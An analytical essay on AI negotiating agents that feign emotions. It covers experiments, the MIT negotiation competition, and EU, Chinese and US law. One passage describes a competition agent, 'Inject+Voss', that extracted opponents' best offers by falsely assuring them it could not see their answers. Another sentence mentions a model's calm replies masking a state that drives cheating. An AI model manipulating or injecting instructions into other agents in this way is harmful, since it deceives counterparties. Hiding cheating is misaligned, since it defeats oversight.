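In the 2026 experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, participants played for money and knew that they were playing GPT-5.2. A single chat with it before a game still raised their cooperation sharply. Participants who chatted with the AI before every round cooperated in 85% of rounds, compared with 76% for those who chatted with another person before every round. The gap had nearly disappeared by the last three of the seven games, so the safest conclusion is that people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person.

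The comparison between people and AI is imperfect because the two groups played in different university laboratories, and the chat window was open for 120 seconds with the AI but 40 seconds with another person. The experiment also had no group in which people played each other without chatting, so it cannot show whether conversation removed a bias against machines or no such bias existed in this setting.

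People talked to the AI as more than a tool. They included social or emotional content in 19% of their turns with the AI and 9% of their turns with other people, though the difference was not statistically clear. They also usually kept their promises to cooperate.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that cooperation required only a chance to agree on a rule and an AI that followed it, not emotional language. But they did not vary how warm the AI sounded, so warmth might have increased cooperation further or made no difference. People also had good reason to believe GPT-5.2, because it rarely defected first. The experiment therefore does not show how quickly they would have stopped trusting an AI whose friendly words were false.

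They also cite a 2025 experiment by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov in which communication increased cooperation with language models in one-shot games. Agreements are harder to enforce in these games because the players will not meet again. People who cooperate after such a conversation may therefore be trusting the machine's words more than is justified under the theory of cheap talk.

People may believe a machine and still cooperate with it less. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Similarly, someone might take a machine's smile as a sincere sign that it will cooperate, and see a chance to exploit it. Researchers who measured only cooperation would conclude that this person had discounted the display, even though the person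 fully believed it.

Bargaining experiments show a penalty for being labelled as AI even without emotional displays. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points, and at least two players had to agree on the split. All 2,234 participants were human, but some were labelled as AI to the other players. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less. They received smaller opening offers and joined slightly fewer agreements, but most of the gap came from receiving less in the agreements they joined.

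The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds, and it was not clearly smaller when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, as purchasing agents usually do. Experience did, however, seem to increase cooperation with GPT-5.2. Without any chat, the share of rounds in which it and the participant both cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

The incentives may explain this difference. In the dilemma, people who learned that the AI would return their cooperation could earn more by cooperating. In the bargaining game, people who offered less to an "AI" kept more for themselves if it accepted, so experience gave them no similar reason to change. Likewise, people may have a reason to learn which emotional displays are false only if they later see what they lost by believing them.

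### Beyond the laboratory

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether people respond to an AI negotiator's warmth and dominance as they would to a person's. The most direct tests are old and used animated faces. An agent that writes fluent emails reminds people less that they are dealing with a machine than a drawn face does, and it can explain its supposed disappointment by referring to the actual deal. This could make its emotions more persuasive, but the experiments with faces cannot show whether it does.

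The stakes in the face experiments were also tiny. In 2020, de Melo and Terada paid everyone $2.50 and held one $30 lottery for all 321 participants, so the average participant's chance of winning was worth about nine cents. Anwar and Georgalos paid more, about £10 on average beyond the attendance fee, but that is still far less than the value of a typical business purchase. Larger stakes might make people examine an agent's motives more carefully. They might also make people more afraid of losing the deal, and angry messages work partly through that fear.

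Finally, the experiments that compared people with machines told participants which one they were facing. But a dealer may get an email signed "Anna, Purchasing" and have no reason to suspect that a machine wrote it. If the email expresses disappointment, the dealer may cut the price, even if they would have ignored disappointment they knew came from a machine.

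## What happens when the reader of the display is another AI

The forklift dealer may leave the sale to an agent too. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), and some of those suppliers will probably answer with agents of their own. If a purchasing agent writes to one of them that it is "really disappointed", the only reader is another language model.

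An AI seller might treat a buyer's complaint as empty talk and hold its price. But it learned to negotiate from human writing, in which people often warm to a friendly buyer and worry about losing an angry one, so it might cut the price as a human dealer would.

### Faces shown to language models

In their October 2026 study, de Melo and colleagues repeated the experiment in which 711 people had played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, this time with AI models as the players. Each model first learned that its partner's reputation was good, bad or unknown. The partner then followed either a generous or an extortionate script. After every round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face without a caption. The faces followed the cooperative or competitive pattern of joy and regret, or stayed neutral.

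The instructions described the partner as a participant from an online pool, which implied that the display came from a person. A model might give less weight to a face if told that another AI controlled it.

The first study used three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which answer without reasoning at length first. Cooperation averaged 54.6% with cooperative faces and 43.6% with competitive ones, in an analysis that also included the human players. The second study used Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which do reason before answering. Their average cooperation hardly depended on the face; the published statistics imply a difference of at most about two percentage points between any two of the three facial patterns. The same models cooperated in 17.7% of rounds with extortionate partners and 91.2% with generous ones, and in 41.5% of rounds with partners who had a bad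 reputation and 61.9% with those who had a good one.

The table gives the effect sizes for each model, again as partial eta squared.

| | Strategy | Reputation | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |

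The figure for faces among people was 0.015, but this doesn't establish that Gemini 2.0 Flash is seven times as sensitive as a person. The older models varied much less from run to run than people do, which makes this measure larger for the same difference in behaviour. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer. Gemini was the most sensitive to faces in both generations, and Claude the least, so the choice of developer may matter as much as whether the model reasons.

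Before each round, every model rated how likely its partner was to cooperate. The partner's faces clearly shifted the reasoning models' ratings (0.102), at least as much as the older models' (0.083). Before the final round with a generous partner of good reputation, GPT-5.2 rated the partner's likelihood of cooperating at 0.88 on average after cooperative faces and 0.48 after competitive ones. This is reasonable, since a partner that looks regretful whenever both sides cooperate might well defect once it has nothing to lose. GPT-5.2 still defected every time, whichever faces it had seen. A player that cares only about points doesn't need to predict its partner's move in the last round.

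De Melo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely on the best evidence available, usually the partner's moves, and turn to emotion when other evidence is missing or contradictory. The best support for this comes from the last round. The next table shows how often each model cooperated with a generous partner in that round, averaged over the three reputations.

| Cooperation in the last round | Cooperative faces | Neutral faces | Competitive faces |
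|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 74% | 65% |
| Claude 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 73% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the partner had a good reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated in ten of ten runs after cooperative faces and eight of ten after competitive ones. When the reputation was unknown, the counts were eight and two, and when it was bad, five and zero. The faces mattered more when Gemini had less reason to trust its partner, which fits the explanation. But each count comes from only ten runs, all of a single model. The faces also never predicted the partner's moves, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would learn to rely on faces that did.

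For anyone playing against these models, the last round matters more than the facial expressions. A partner that has cooperated throughout can defect at the end against Claude 4.6 and get 7 points instead of 5. The same partner should expect GPT-5.2 to defect, and would gain nothing by smiling.

Reasoning may not be why the newer models showed no overall response to faces, since they also differ from the older models in training data, size and safety tuning. The newer models had to explain every decision, while the older models did so only in separate runs, and having to explain a choice can change it. Each older model also played 39 games per condition, while each newer one played only 10. The smaller number makes it harder to detect effects in particular conditions, though it can hardly explain the missing overall effect when the averages were so close together. A cleaner test would use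 one model and vary only how long it reasons.

A similar test used the harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and still reacted to the partner's face, even though it had no bearing on which choice earned more. The newer models always cooperated, and with their reasoning set to a minimum they still did so in every round but one. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from training rather than from reasoning during the game. The older models' behaviour also suggests that some of their response to faces was habit, because inferring the partner's intentions would have been useless in this game.

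Six open models gave less regular results. Faces had a clear effect only on Gemma 4, mainly when the partner's reputation was unknown. Some of the others may have been bad at reading facial expressions.

### One free sentence before each move

Agents that deal with each other will mostly exchange text. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with or without a free one-sentence message before each move. They told the models that the messages were not binding. They tested four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and presented the game in six ways, for instance as a business decision or as teamwork.

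Messages made the average cooperation rate clearly smoother from round to round in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and presentation. That does not mean the models cooperated more, because a pair that defects in every round also has a perfectly steady cooperation rate.

A follow-up by Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, covered four games and 19,200 pairs. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. This time cooperation did rise, with both agents choosing the cooperative move 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game. They also earned more.

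Much of the improvement came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which changed their move more than 90% of the time without messages, often cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. They did this even in a harmony game, where cooperating always gave a higher payoff. An agent that alternates like this has no settled plan for a message to reveal, so the messages probably helped the models settle on one. For the other two models, Gemma and Falcon, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and play became less steady in 5 of their 48 combinations of game and presentation.

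The content of the messages did seem to matter. Lorè and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from messages about putting oneself first. When they removed it while the models chose their moves, the models switched more often. Neither study tested emotional messages in particular, but an agent that responds to "let's both do well" may also respond to warmth.

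Communication can reduce cooperation. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), messages in ordinary language made the larger model Mistral Large cooperate less in the last round of a repeated dilemma. The models' play also followed much the same course with and without communication, which suggests that the structure of the game determined much of it.

### The MIT negotiation competition

The largest body of evidence on tone between agents comes from a tournament that Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of MIT ran with colleagues in 2025. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the second, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent, in more than 180,000 negotiations altogether. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini,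 so only their instructions differed.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests, for example with an ambitious first offer. One researcher also scored a fifth of the instructions by hand, and the two sets of scores agreed well. The scores describe what people told their agents to do, not what the agents wrote.

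Warmer agents reached more deals in all four negotiations, which is the only reason they earned more on average. The table shows how an agent's earnings changed for every 50 extra points of warmth, at a given level of dominance. A failed sale counted as zero, and a failed contract negotiation as 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

| Negotiation | All negotiations | Completed deals only |
|---|---|---|
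| Table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

When a deal went through, the warmer agent usually got slightly worse terms, though the difference for the chair was too small to distinguish from zero. This comparison may overstate how much warmth worsens an agent's terms, because a cold agent's completed deals are disproportionately with opponents who gave in.

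In the rental negotiation, warmth led to worse terms but was still worthwhile, because reaching a deal mattered much more. Agents that completed a deal earned about 2,700 points on average, compared with 500 for those that did not. The published estimates imply that 50 extra points of warmth went with a deal rate roughly 12 percentage points higher, and a rise of less than 3 percentage points would have made up for the worse terms. Warmth would help less if agents lost fewer points by failing to reach a deal, or if failure was unlikely anyway. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan makes a similar point, that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly.

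The two sides together also created more value when an agent was warmer, but again only because more deals went through. Completed contracts were worth about the same in total whether the agent was warm or cold. AI agents also filled in a standard satisfaction questionnaire on behalf of each negotiator. Warmer agents received better ratings from the other side overall, almost entirely because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, 50 extra points of warmth raised the rating by 0.02 or less, when ratings averaged around 5.7.

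Dominance brought smaller gains. Fifty extra points of dominance were associated with about $3 more in the chair sale, but with no clear difference in average earnings elsewhere. Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse, but in the statistical analysis, failed negotiations were associated with a lack of warmth, and dominance made no clear difference. An agent could therefore push hard without losing deals if it was also friendly. Warmth and dominance together accounted for 1% or less of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations.

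A selling agent that can get a buyer's limit by asking for it has little reason to study the buyer's complaints, and less need to send signals of its own. One agent, "Inject+Voss", asked its opponents to list three offers, ending with their best and final one, and assured them that it would not be able to see the answers. One buyer listed $100, $110 and $120 for the chair, and the agent accepted $120. Inject+Voss came second in the competition for value claimed.

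### Why warmth paid

The simplest explanation is that a warm tone indicates willingness to deal, which gives the other side a reason to keep talking. That inference would have been correct in this competition, where agents gained more from an opponent's warmth than from their own. In the table sale, 50 extra points of warmth were worth $13.50 to an agent when the warmth was its opponent's and $6 when it was its own. The order was the same in the other three negotiations.

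If an instruction to be kind makes an agent concede more, its opponents may be responding to the better offers rather than to its tone. An assigned emotion can change an agent's decisions as well as its words, as it did with the happy and angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe*.

MIT Sloan describes two agents that illustrate the difficulty. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get the best deal, and it did well on most measures. In the chair sale, the seller could return the chair to the shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120. In one negotiation, "The Art of the Deal" called an offer of $120 "laughable" and refused to go below $140, so the buyer left. The insult can't have helped, but a sensible buyer would have refused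 to pay $140 even to a polite seller.

In one of its sales, "Therapist 2.0" opened at $150, as "The Art of the Deal" had, but then came down in small steps, asked about the buyer's plans for the chair, and closed at $126 with a cushion included. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6, the buyer would have done better at the shop. The seller may have gained at the buyer's expense because of its tone, its gradual concessions, or the cushion, which it added because it had been instructed to include something other than money in the offer.

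Models may also respond to warmth out of habit, regardless of what it signals. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) cites research in which language models inherited human biases, and argues that training them to be helpful assistants makes them especially sensitive to how other agents behave. A model with this habit would stay longer with a friendly opponent even if the offers were identical. In the experiment with faces, the older models cooperated more with a friendly-looking partner even though its strategy was the same. One of them was GPT-4o, and the competition used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. If habit explains the result, warmth may be less effective against newer models, since faces had no clear effect on GPT-5.2's overall cooperation. The effect may also depend on the opposing model, as the sellers in the EvoEmo experiments conceded to different emotions.

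Tactics that accompany warmth may instead explain why warm agents reached more deals. Agents instructed to be 50 points warmer asked about one extra question in every five messages. Warmer agents also expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, and all three habits were associated with reaching deals. Questions can reveal, for example, that a tenant cares more about the move-in date than the rent, which helps the two sides find a contract that suits both. If warm agents had succeeded in this way, their completed contracts should have been worth more in total, but they were not. This is weak evidence, because nearly all completed employment contracts came close to the same total, which left little room for skill to show. Questions could also have kept the other side talking without improving the terms.

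Every agent in the competition met every other, so warm agents did not do better by drawing easier opponents. But the participants chose their own instructions, and those who thought to ask for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. More data from the same tournament could not fully separate the effect of warmth from the effect of better instructions.

To test whether asking for warmth causes more deals, experimenters could run each of the 197 sets of instructions with and without an added request to be warm. To test whether the tone itself matters, they could let the agents decide their offers as usual and have another model rewrite each message in a warmer or colder tone without changing its content. If the warmer messages still led to more deals, neither extra concessions nor better questions could be the reason. Lorè and colleagues used a similar method, replaying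 the same game history with a different message to see how the next choice changed.

Why warmth works would matter most once many deployers had learned from the competition. If it works because it indicates willingness to deal, it will stop working when deployers who don't intend to concede ask for it too. If agents respond to it out of habit, they could all be warm and keep closing more deals, at least until developers train the habit out. However, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average after seeing their first-round results.

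## Laws, standards and company rules on simulated emotion

Most current rules on emotional AI target companion chatbots, which can harm people by making them dependent. An agent that haggles can instead harm people by getting them to pay more than they needed to.

Suppose a furniture retailer's AI agent bargains with customers online and lists a sofa at €900, though it would accept €600. A customer offers €650, and the agent replies that it is "hurt" by such a low offer. The customer apologises and pays €720. The retailer has told the agent to say this after every first offer, so the customer learns nothing from it about the retailer's lowest price and pays €70 more because of it.

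### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025, and Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. In Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
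3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes them significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition holds because the retailer uses the system. The second may also hold. The word "hurt" is not subliminal, because the customer reads it, but it could be deceptive, because it presents a scripted line as a reaction to this particular offer. The retailer's lawyers could argue that the line was not "purposefully" deceptive. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. It could therefore apply to a system like EvoEmo, which finds profitable emotions by trial and error.

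The third condition, material distortion, requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The second part is easier to prove. A regulator could compare 1,000 sales in which the agent said it was hurt with 1,000 in which it did not. If customers paid €30 more on average in the first group, the agent's statement changed what they did.

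That would not prove that it impaired the customers' ability to decide. They could see the sofa and the list price and could look at other shops, and people who haggle expect some acting. Feigned anger might come closer to impairing that ability, since anger works partly through fear, but a customer who can close the browser window has little to fear.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, includes harm to financial interests only if the effects are "sufficiently important". It also states that common and lawful commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, treat distortion and harm as separate tests. They direct regulators to consider factors such as how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people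 it affects and how vulnerable they are.

A loss of €70 on a sofa is unlikely to qualify. The Act does mention harm to groups, and the retailer might take €70 from each of 100,000 customers, or €7 million altogether. Even so, the effect on any one customer's finances would be hard to call important.

Feigned anger in an ordinary price negotiation therefore probably does not breach Article 5. It could when much more is at stake, as in debt collection, one of the settings in which Long and colleagues trained EmoDistill. An agent that frightened a debtor into a repayment plan that left no money for rent might well cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. This ban could apply to the debtor too, but it has similar tests of distortion and harm. Fines for breaching either ban can reach €35 million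 or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the Act, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to start on the same day, but the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, warns companies not to assume that the transparency duties were postponed too. The only exception is that generative systems already on the market have more time to label their output. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that this extension does not cover the duty for systems that interact directly with people.

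Under that duty, the provider must design such a system so that people learn, no later than the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The only general exception is where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that builds a branded sales agent on someone else's model would probably be its provider. If the retailer instead buys a finished product, it would usually be only a deployer, and the duty would fall on the company that sold the product.

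The retailer in the sofa case can comply with Article 50 by putting one line at the top of the chat window, such as "You are talking to our AI sales assistant". The agent may then say that it is hurt. The article does not require anyone to tell the customer that the retailer scripted the emotion, or that the agent says the same thing to everybody. The experiments on labelled faces and messages give little reason to think the line alone would protect the customer.

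Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me*, a briefing from another law firm, divides Article 50 into four duties, which cover interactive AI, synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. A deployer must therefore tell customers if its agent reads their emotions from their faces or voices, as the negotiating robot built by Keskin and colleagues did from faces. There is no matching duty for an agent that only displays emotions. The emotion-recognition duty does not cover an agent that guesses a customer's mood from typed messages, because the Act defines emotion recognition by the use of biometric data.

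### Rules written for companions

China has gone further than the EU in regulating AI that behaves like a person. Its cyberspace regulator and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, the authorities were responding to the rapid growth of companion apps and identified risks including emotional dependency and psychological harm.

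In its consultation draft of December 2025, the regulator had also proposed to forbid providers from using "emotional traps" to induce users to make unreasonable choices, a description that would fit the sofa sale fairly well.

But the measures probably don't cover the retailer. As Just Security explains, they apply to services for the Chinese public that imitate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication and sustain an emotional interaction. They exempt ordinary customer service. An agent that expresses hurt once while selling a sofa hardly sustains an emotional interaction, and the retailer could also call it customer service. A virtual shopkeeper that chats with customers every evening and acts hurt when they buy elsewhere would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

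California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, has human-like features and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes bots that companies use solely for customer service or for their own operations.

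Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned before the bill passed that its definition of a companion chatbot might cover ordinary website assistants. A retailer's agent that remembers customers and asks about their families could be covered, because the exclusion applies only to bots used solely for purposes such as customer service.

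Even then, the law would not forbid the agent to say it was hurt. A California Legislature analysis of the bill criticised chatbots that send messages such as "I miss you" to guilt users into coming back, a tactic close to the needy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The enacted law does not ban such messages. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and take extra precautions with users they know to be minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

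New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, also requires disclosure and a procedure for users at risk of suicide. It too excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Its definition is slightly narrower because it refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start conversations unprompted.

### Ordinary consumer law

Older laws fit the sofa sale more closely because they were written to regulate selling. For example, California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale. A retailer that discloses that it is using a bot is not liable under this law. The law could apply if the retailer had named its agent "Anna" and let customers believe she was a hurt saleswoman.

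United States federal law has a broader ban on unfair or deceptive practices, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

The agent's sentence, "I'm hurt by that offer", is meant to affect the price. Whether it misleads a reasonable customer depends on what the customer takes it to mean. A customer who knows the agent is software may not take the claim of hurt feelings literally, and a court could not easily establish whether that claim is true. The sentence also suggests that €650 is well below what the retailer can accept. This second claim is more useful to a regulator, and it is false, because the retailer would have taken €600.

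But the law has long tolerated bluffing about prices. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but according to the official comment, negotiators do not ordinarily treat estimates of price, or of what a party would settle for, as such statements. The rule does not bind a furniture shop, but a court might treat one the same way. The FTC would have a much stronger case if the agent falsely said that another customer had offered €800.

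The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair without being deceptive. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and its benefits must not outweigh the injury. Under the FTC's policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, so the €7 million total could meet this part of the test even though it does little to satisfy Article 5. The retailer's defence would be that customers can avoid the loss by refusing to raise their offers. The strength of this defence depends on whether people can in fact ignore the display, which the experiments on discounting were meant to test.

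The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 similarly bans practices that mislead the average consumer and are likely to lead them to a purchase they would not otherwise make. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it does not require significant harm. It also lists practices that are always unfair, including telling consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy.

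This may be the closest existing law comes to banning guilt as a sales tactic. It does not cover an agent that only says it is hurt. An agent that said the company would switch it off unless it made the sale would be using the same tactic, but a court would have to decide whether software can have a job.

### Standards for simulated empathy

Deployers can also follow a voluntary standard, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014), which the engineering association IEEE published in June 2024. It gives guidance on developing, deploying and retiring systems that imitate human empathy. According to the IEEE working group, the standard covers any system that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states, and is meant to protect users from "bias, abuse or exploitation".

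The sofa agent falls within the standard's scope because it simulates an emotion, whereas the Chinese and Californian rules would cover it only if it were a companion. But a retailer that ignores the standard faces no penalty unless a law or contract requires compliance.

An extension, IEEE 7014.1, came out in June 2026 and recommends practices for general-purpose AI that works in partnership with people. It covers products marketed as companions, co-pilots, agents or assistants (IEEE, 2026). In a negotiation, that focus on partnership may protect the wrong party, because the partner of a "purchasing agent" is the company that buys it, not the dealer who bargains with it and reads its complaints.

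### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Most retailers will build their agents on another company's model, and that company's rules may constrain what the agents do. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

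OpenAI's Model Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says honesty covers what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to the circumstances of people affected by the model's actions.

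All three values count against the agent's sentence about being hurt, as does OpenAI's advice that the model consider how a user might respond to relevant information. A customer who learned that the agent says the same thing to everyone would presumably not be glad to have paid the extra €70.

The retailer's instructions may still prevail. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In this sale, the retailer is the developer and the customer is the user. If feigned hurt breaches only a default, the retailer can permit it.

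One of OpenAI's red-line principles might apply. OpenAI (2025) committed not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found these principles unchanged. A retailer that makes its agent act hurt in 100,000 sales is operating at scale, but OpenAI may have had propaganda in mind more than retail bargaining.

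OpenAI also removed much of its guidance on style, including passages on kindness and on loving humanity. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The change probably leaves more of an agent's tone to the deployer's instructions. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, is more specific about emotion and manipulation. If Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants it to be able to express them in suitable contexts and not to mask them systematically, though it also expects Claude to hold back as a good professional would. Anthropic later found that a calm reply can accompany an internal state that drives cheating, which is a practical reason to avoid masking.

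But Claude should not express emotions it does not have. Anthropic wants it to avoid deceiving anyone it interacts with, and a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift. In the same post, the writer Patrick McKenzie recalls saying something like "see you later" to Claude, which replied that it would be there when he returned. McKenzie thinks the honesty rule produced this oddly literal answer. If he is right, Claude should also be reluctant to claim hurt feelings when instructed to.

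The constitution's rule on manipulation goes further by limiting Claude to emotional appeals that are "accurate and relevant". If researchers examined Claude during the sofa sale and found a state that resembled hurt, the sentence might be accurate. The appeal would still fail on relevance, because the agent's feelings have no bearing on what the sofa is worth or what the retailer could accept. Claude may keep the €600 limit secret, because declining to reveal a fact is different from creating a false impression of it.

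Anthropic's rules say that Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example by exploiting their emotions or inventing urgency, and deployers cannot override this. Deployers may give Claude a persona, so a retailer could argue that the hurt Claude expresses belongs to a fictional sales character. That argument is weak if the customer does not know about the fiction and pays more because of it.

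The constitution rules out the retailer's tactic more clearly than the other texts do, but the customer cannot enforce it. Although Anthropic trains Claude to follow it, training is imperfect, and a retailer that dislikes the result can choose a model from a developer with no such rule.

### How small changes alter the case

The sofa agent sits just outside most of the laws. Changing one detail of its conduct can bring it within them.

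| What the agent does | Law most likely to apply |
|---|---|
| Says it is hurt and lets the customer think it is a person | Article 50 in the EU; California's law on bots |
| Says it is hurt because another customer has offered €800, when nobody has | Consumer law on deception in the EU and the United States |
| Watches the customer's face to choose the best moment to look hurt | Article 50's duty on emotion recognition |
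| Says it is hurt whenever a lonely regular stops chatting | China's measures; the companion laws of California and New York |
| Acts hurt until a debtor accepts a ruinous settlement | Article 5 |

In the original case, the agent admits to being an AI, says nothing false about the sofa or other buyers, and costs each customer a modest sum. A consumer authority could still argue that the sentence misleads people about the price the retailer would accept. To argue this, it would need to know the retailer's limit and the agent's instructions, which the customer cannot see.

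The forklift dealer has less protection than the sofa customer. The dealer is a business, so the EU's directive on unfair practices does not apply to the sale, and the rules for companions are even less relevant. A false statement of fact could still give the dealer a claim for misrepresentation under ordinary contract law, but "really disappointed" is hardly a statement of fact. Under Article 50, an employee in the EU who reads the message is still entitled to know that an AI is negotiating. If the dealer also uses an agent to negotiate, no person is interacting with the buyer's system, and the duty to disclose the AI no longer applies.

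## Which display rules deployers should adopt

The law leaves most decisions about an agent's tone to its deployer. A deployer that wants its agent's displays to be fair to the other side, or at least believable, could adopt any of five rules:

1. Show no emotion where the two sides' interests conflict.
2. Show only emotions that reflect the agent's real objective or next move. The agent may use "final offer" anger, for example, only if it will walk away.
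3. Back regret with repair, such as a refund or a concession.
4. Disclose that software generates the displays, and what the deployer tuned them to achieve.
5. Do not tune displays on the other side's concessions.

### A neutral tone where interests conflict

An agent following a rule against showing emotion about price would answer the forklift dealer's quote with "We offer €10,000" and leave out "really disappointed". The dealer would lose no information, because buyers with either price limit have reason to claim disappointment. Anyone who can read the messages can check whether the agent follows the rule, even without knowing its price limit. The agent would have one less way to bluff, though it could still do so in plain words.

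The rule would most help people who can't easily go elsewhere. *Personality engineering with AI agents* cites experiments by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which people conceded to anger only when they had poor alternatives.

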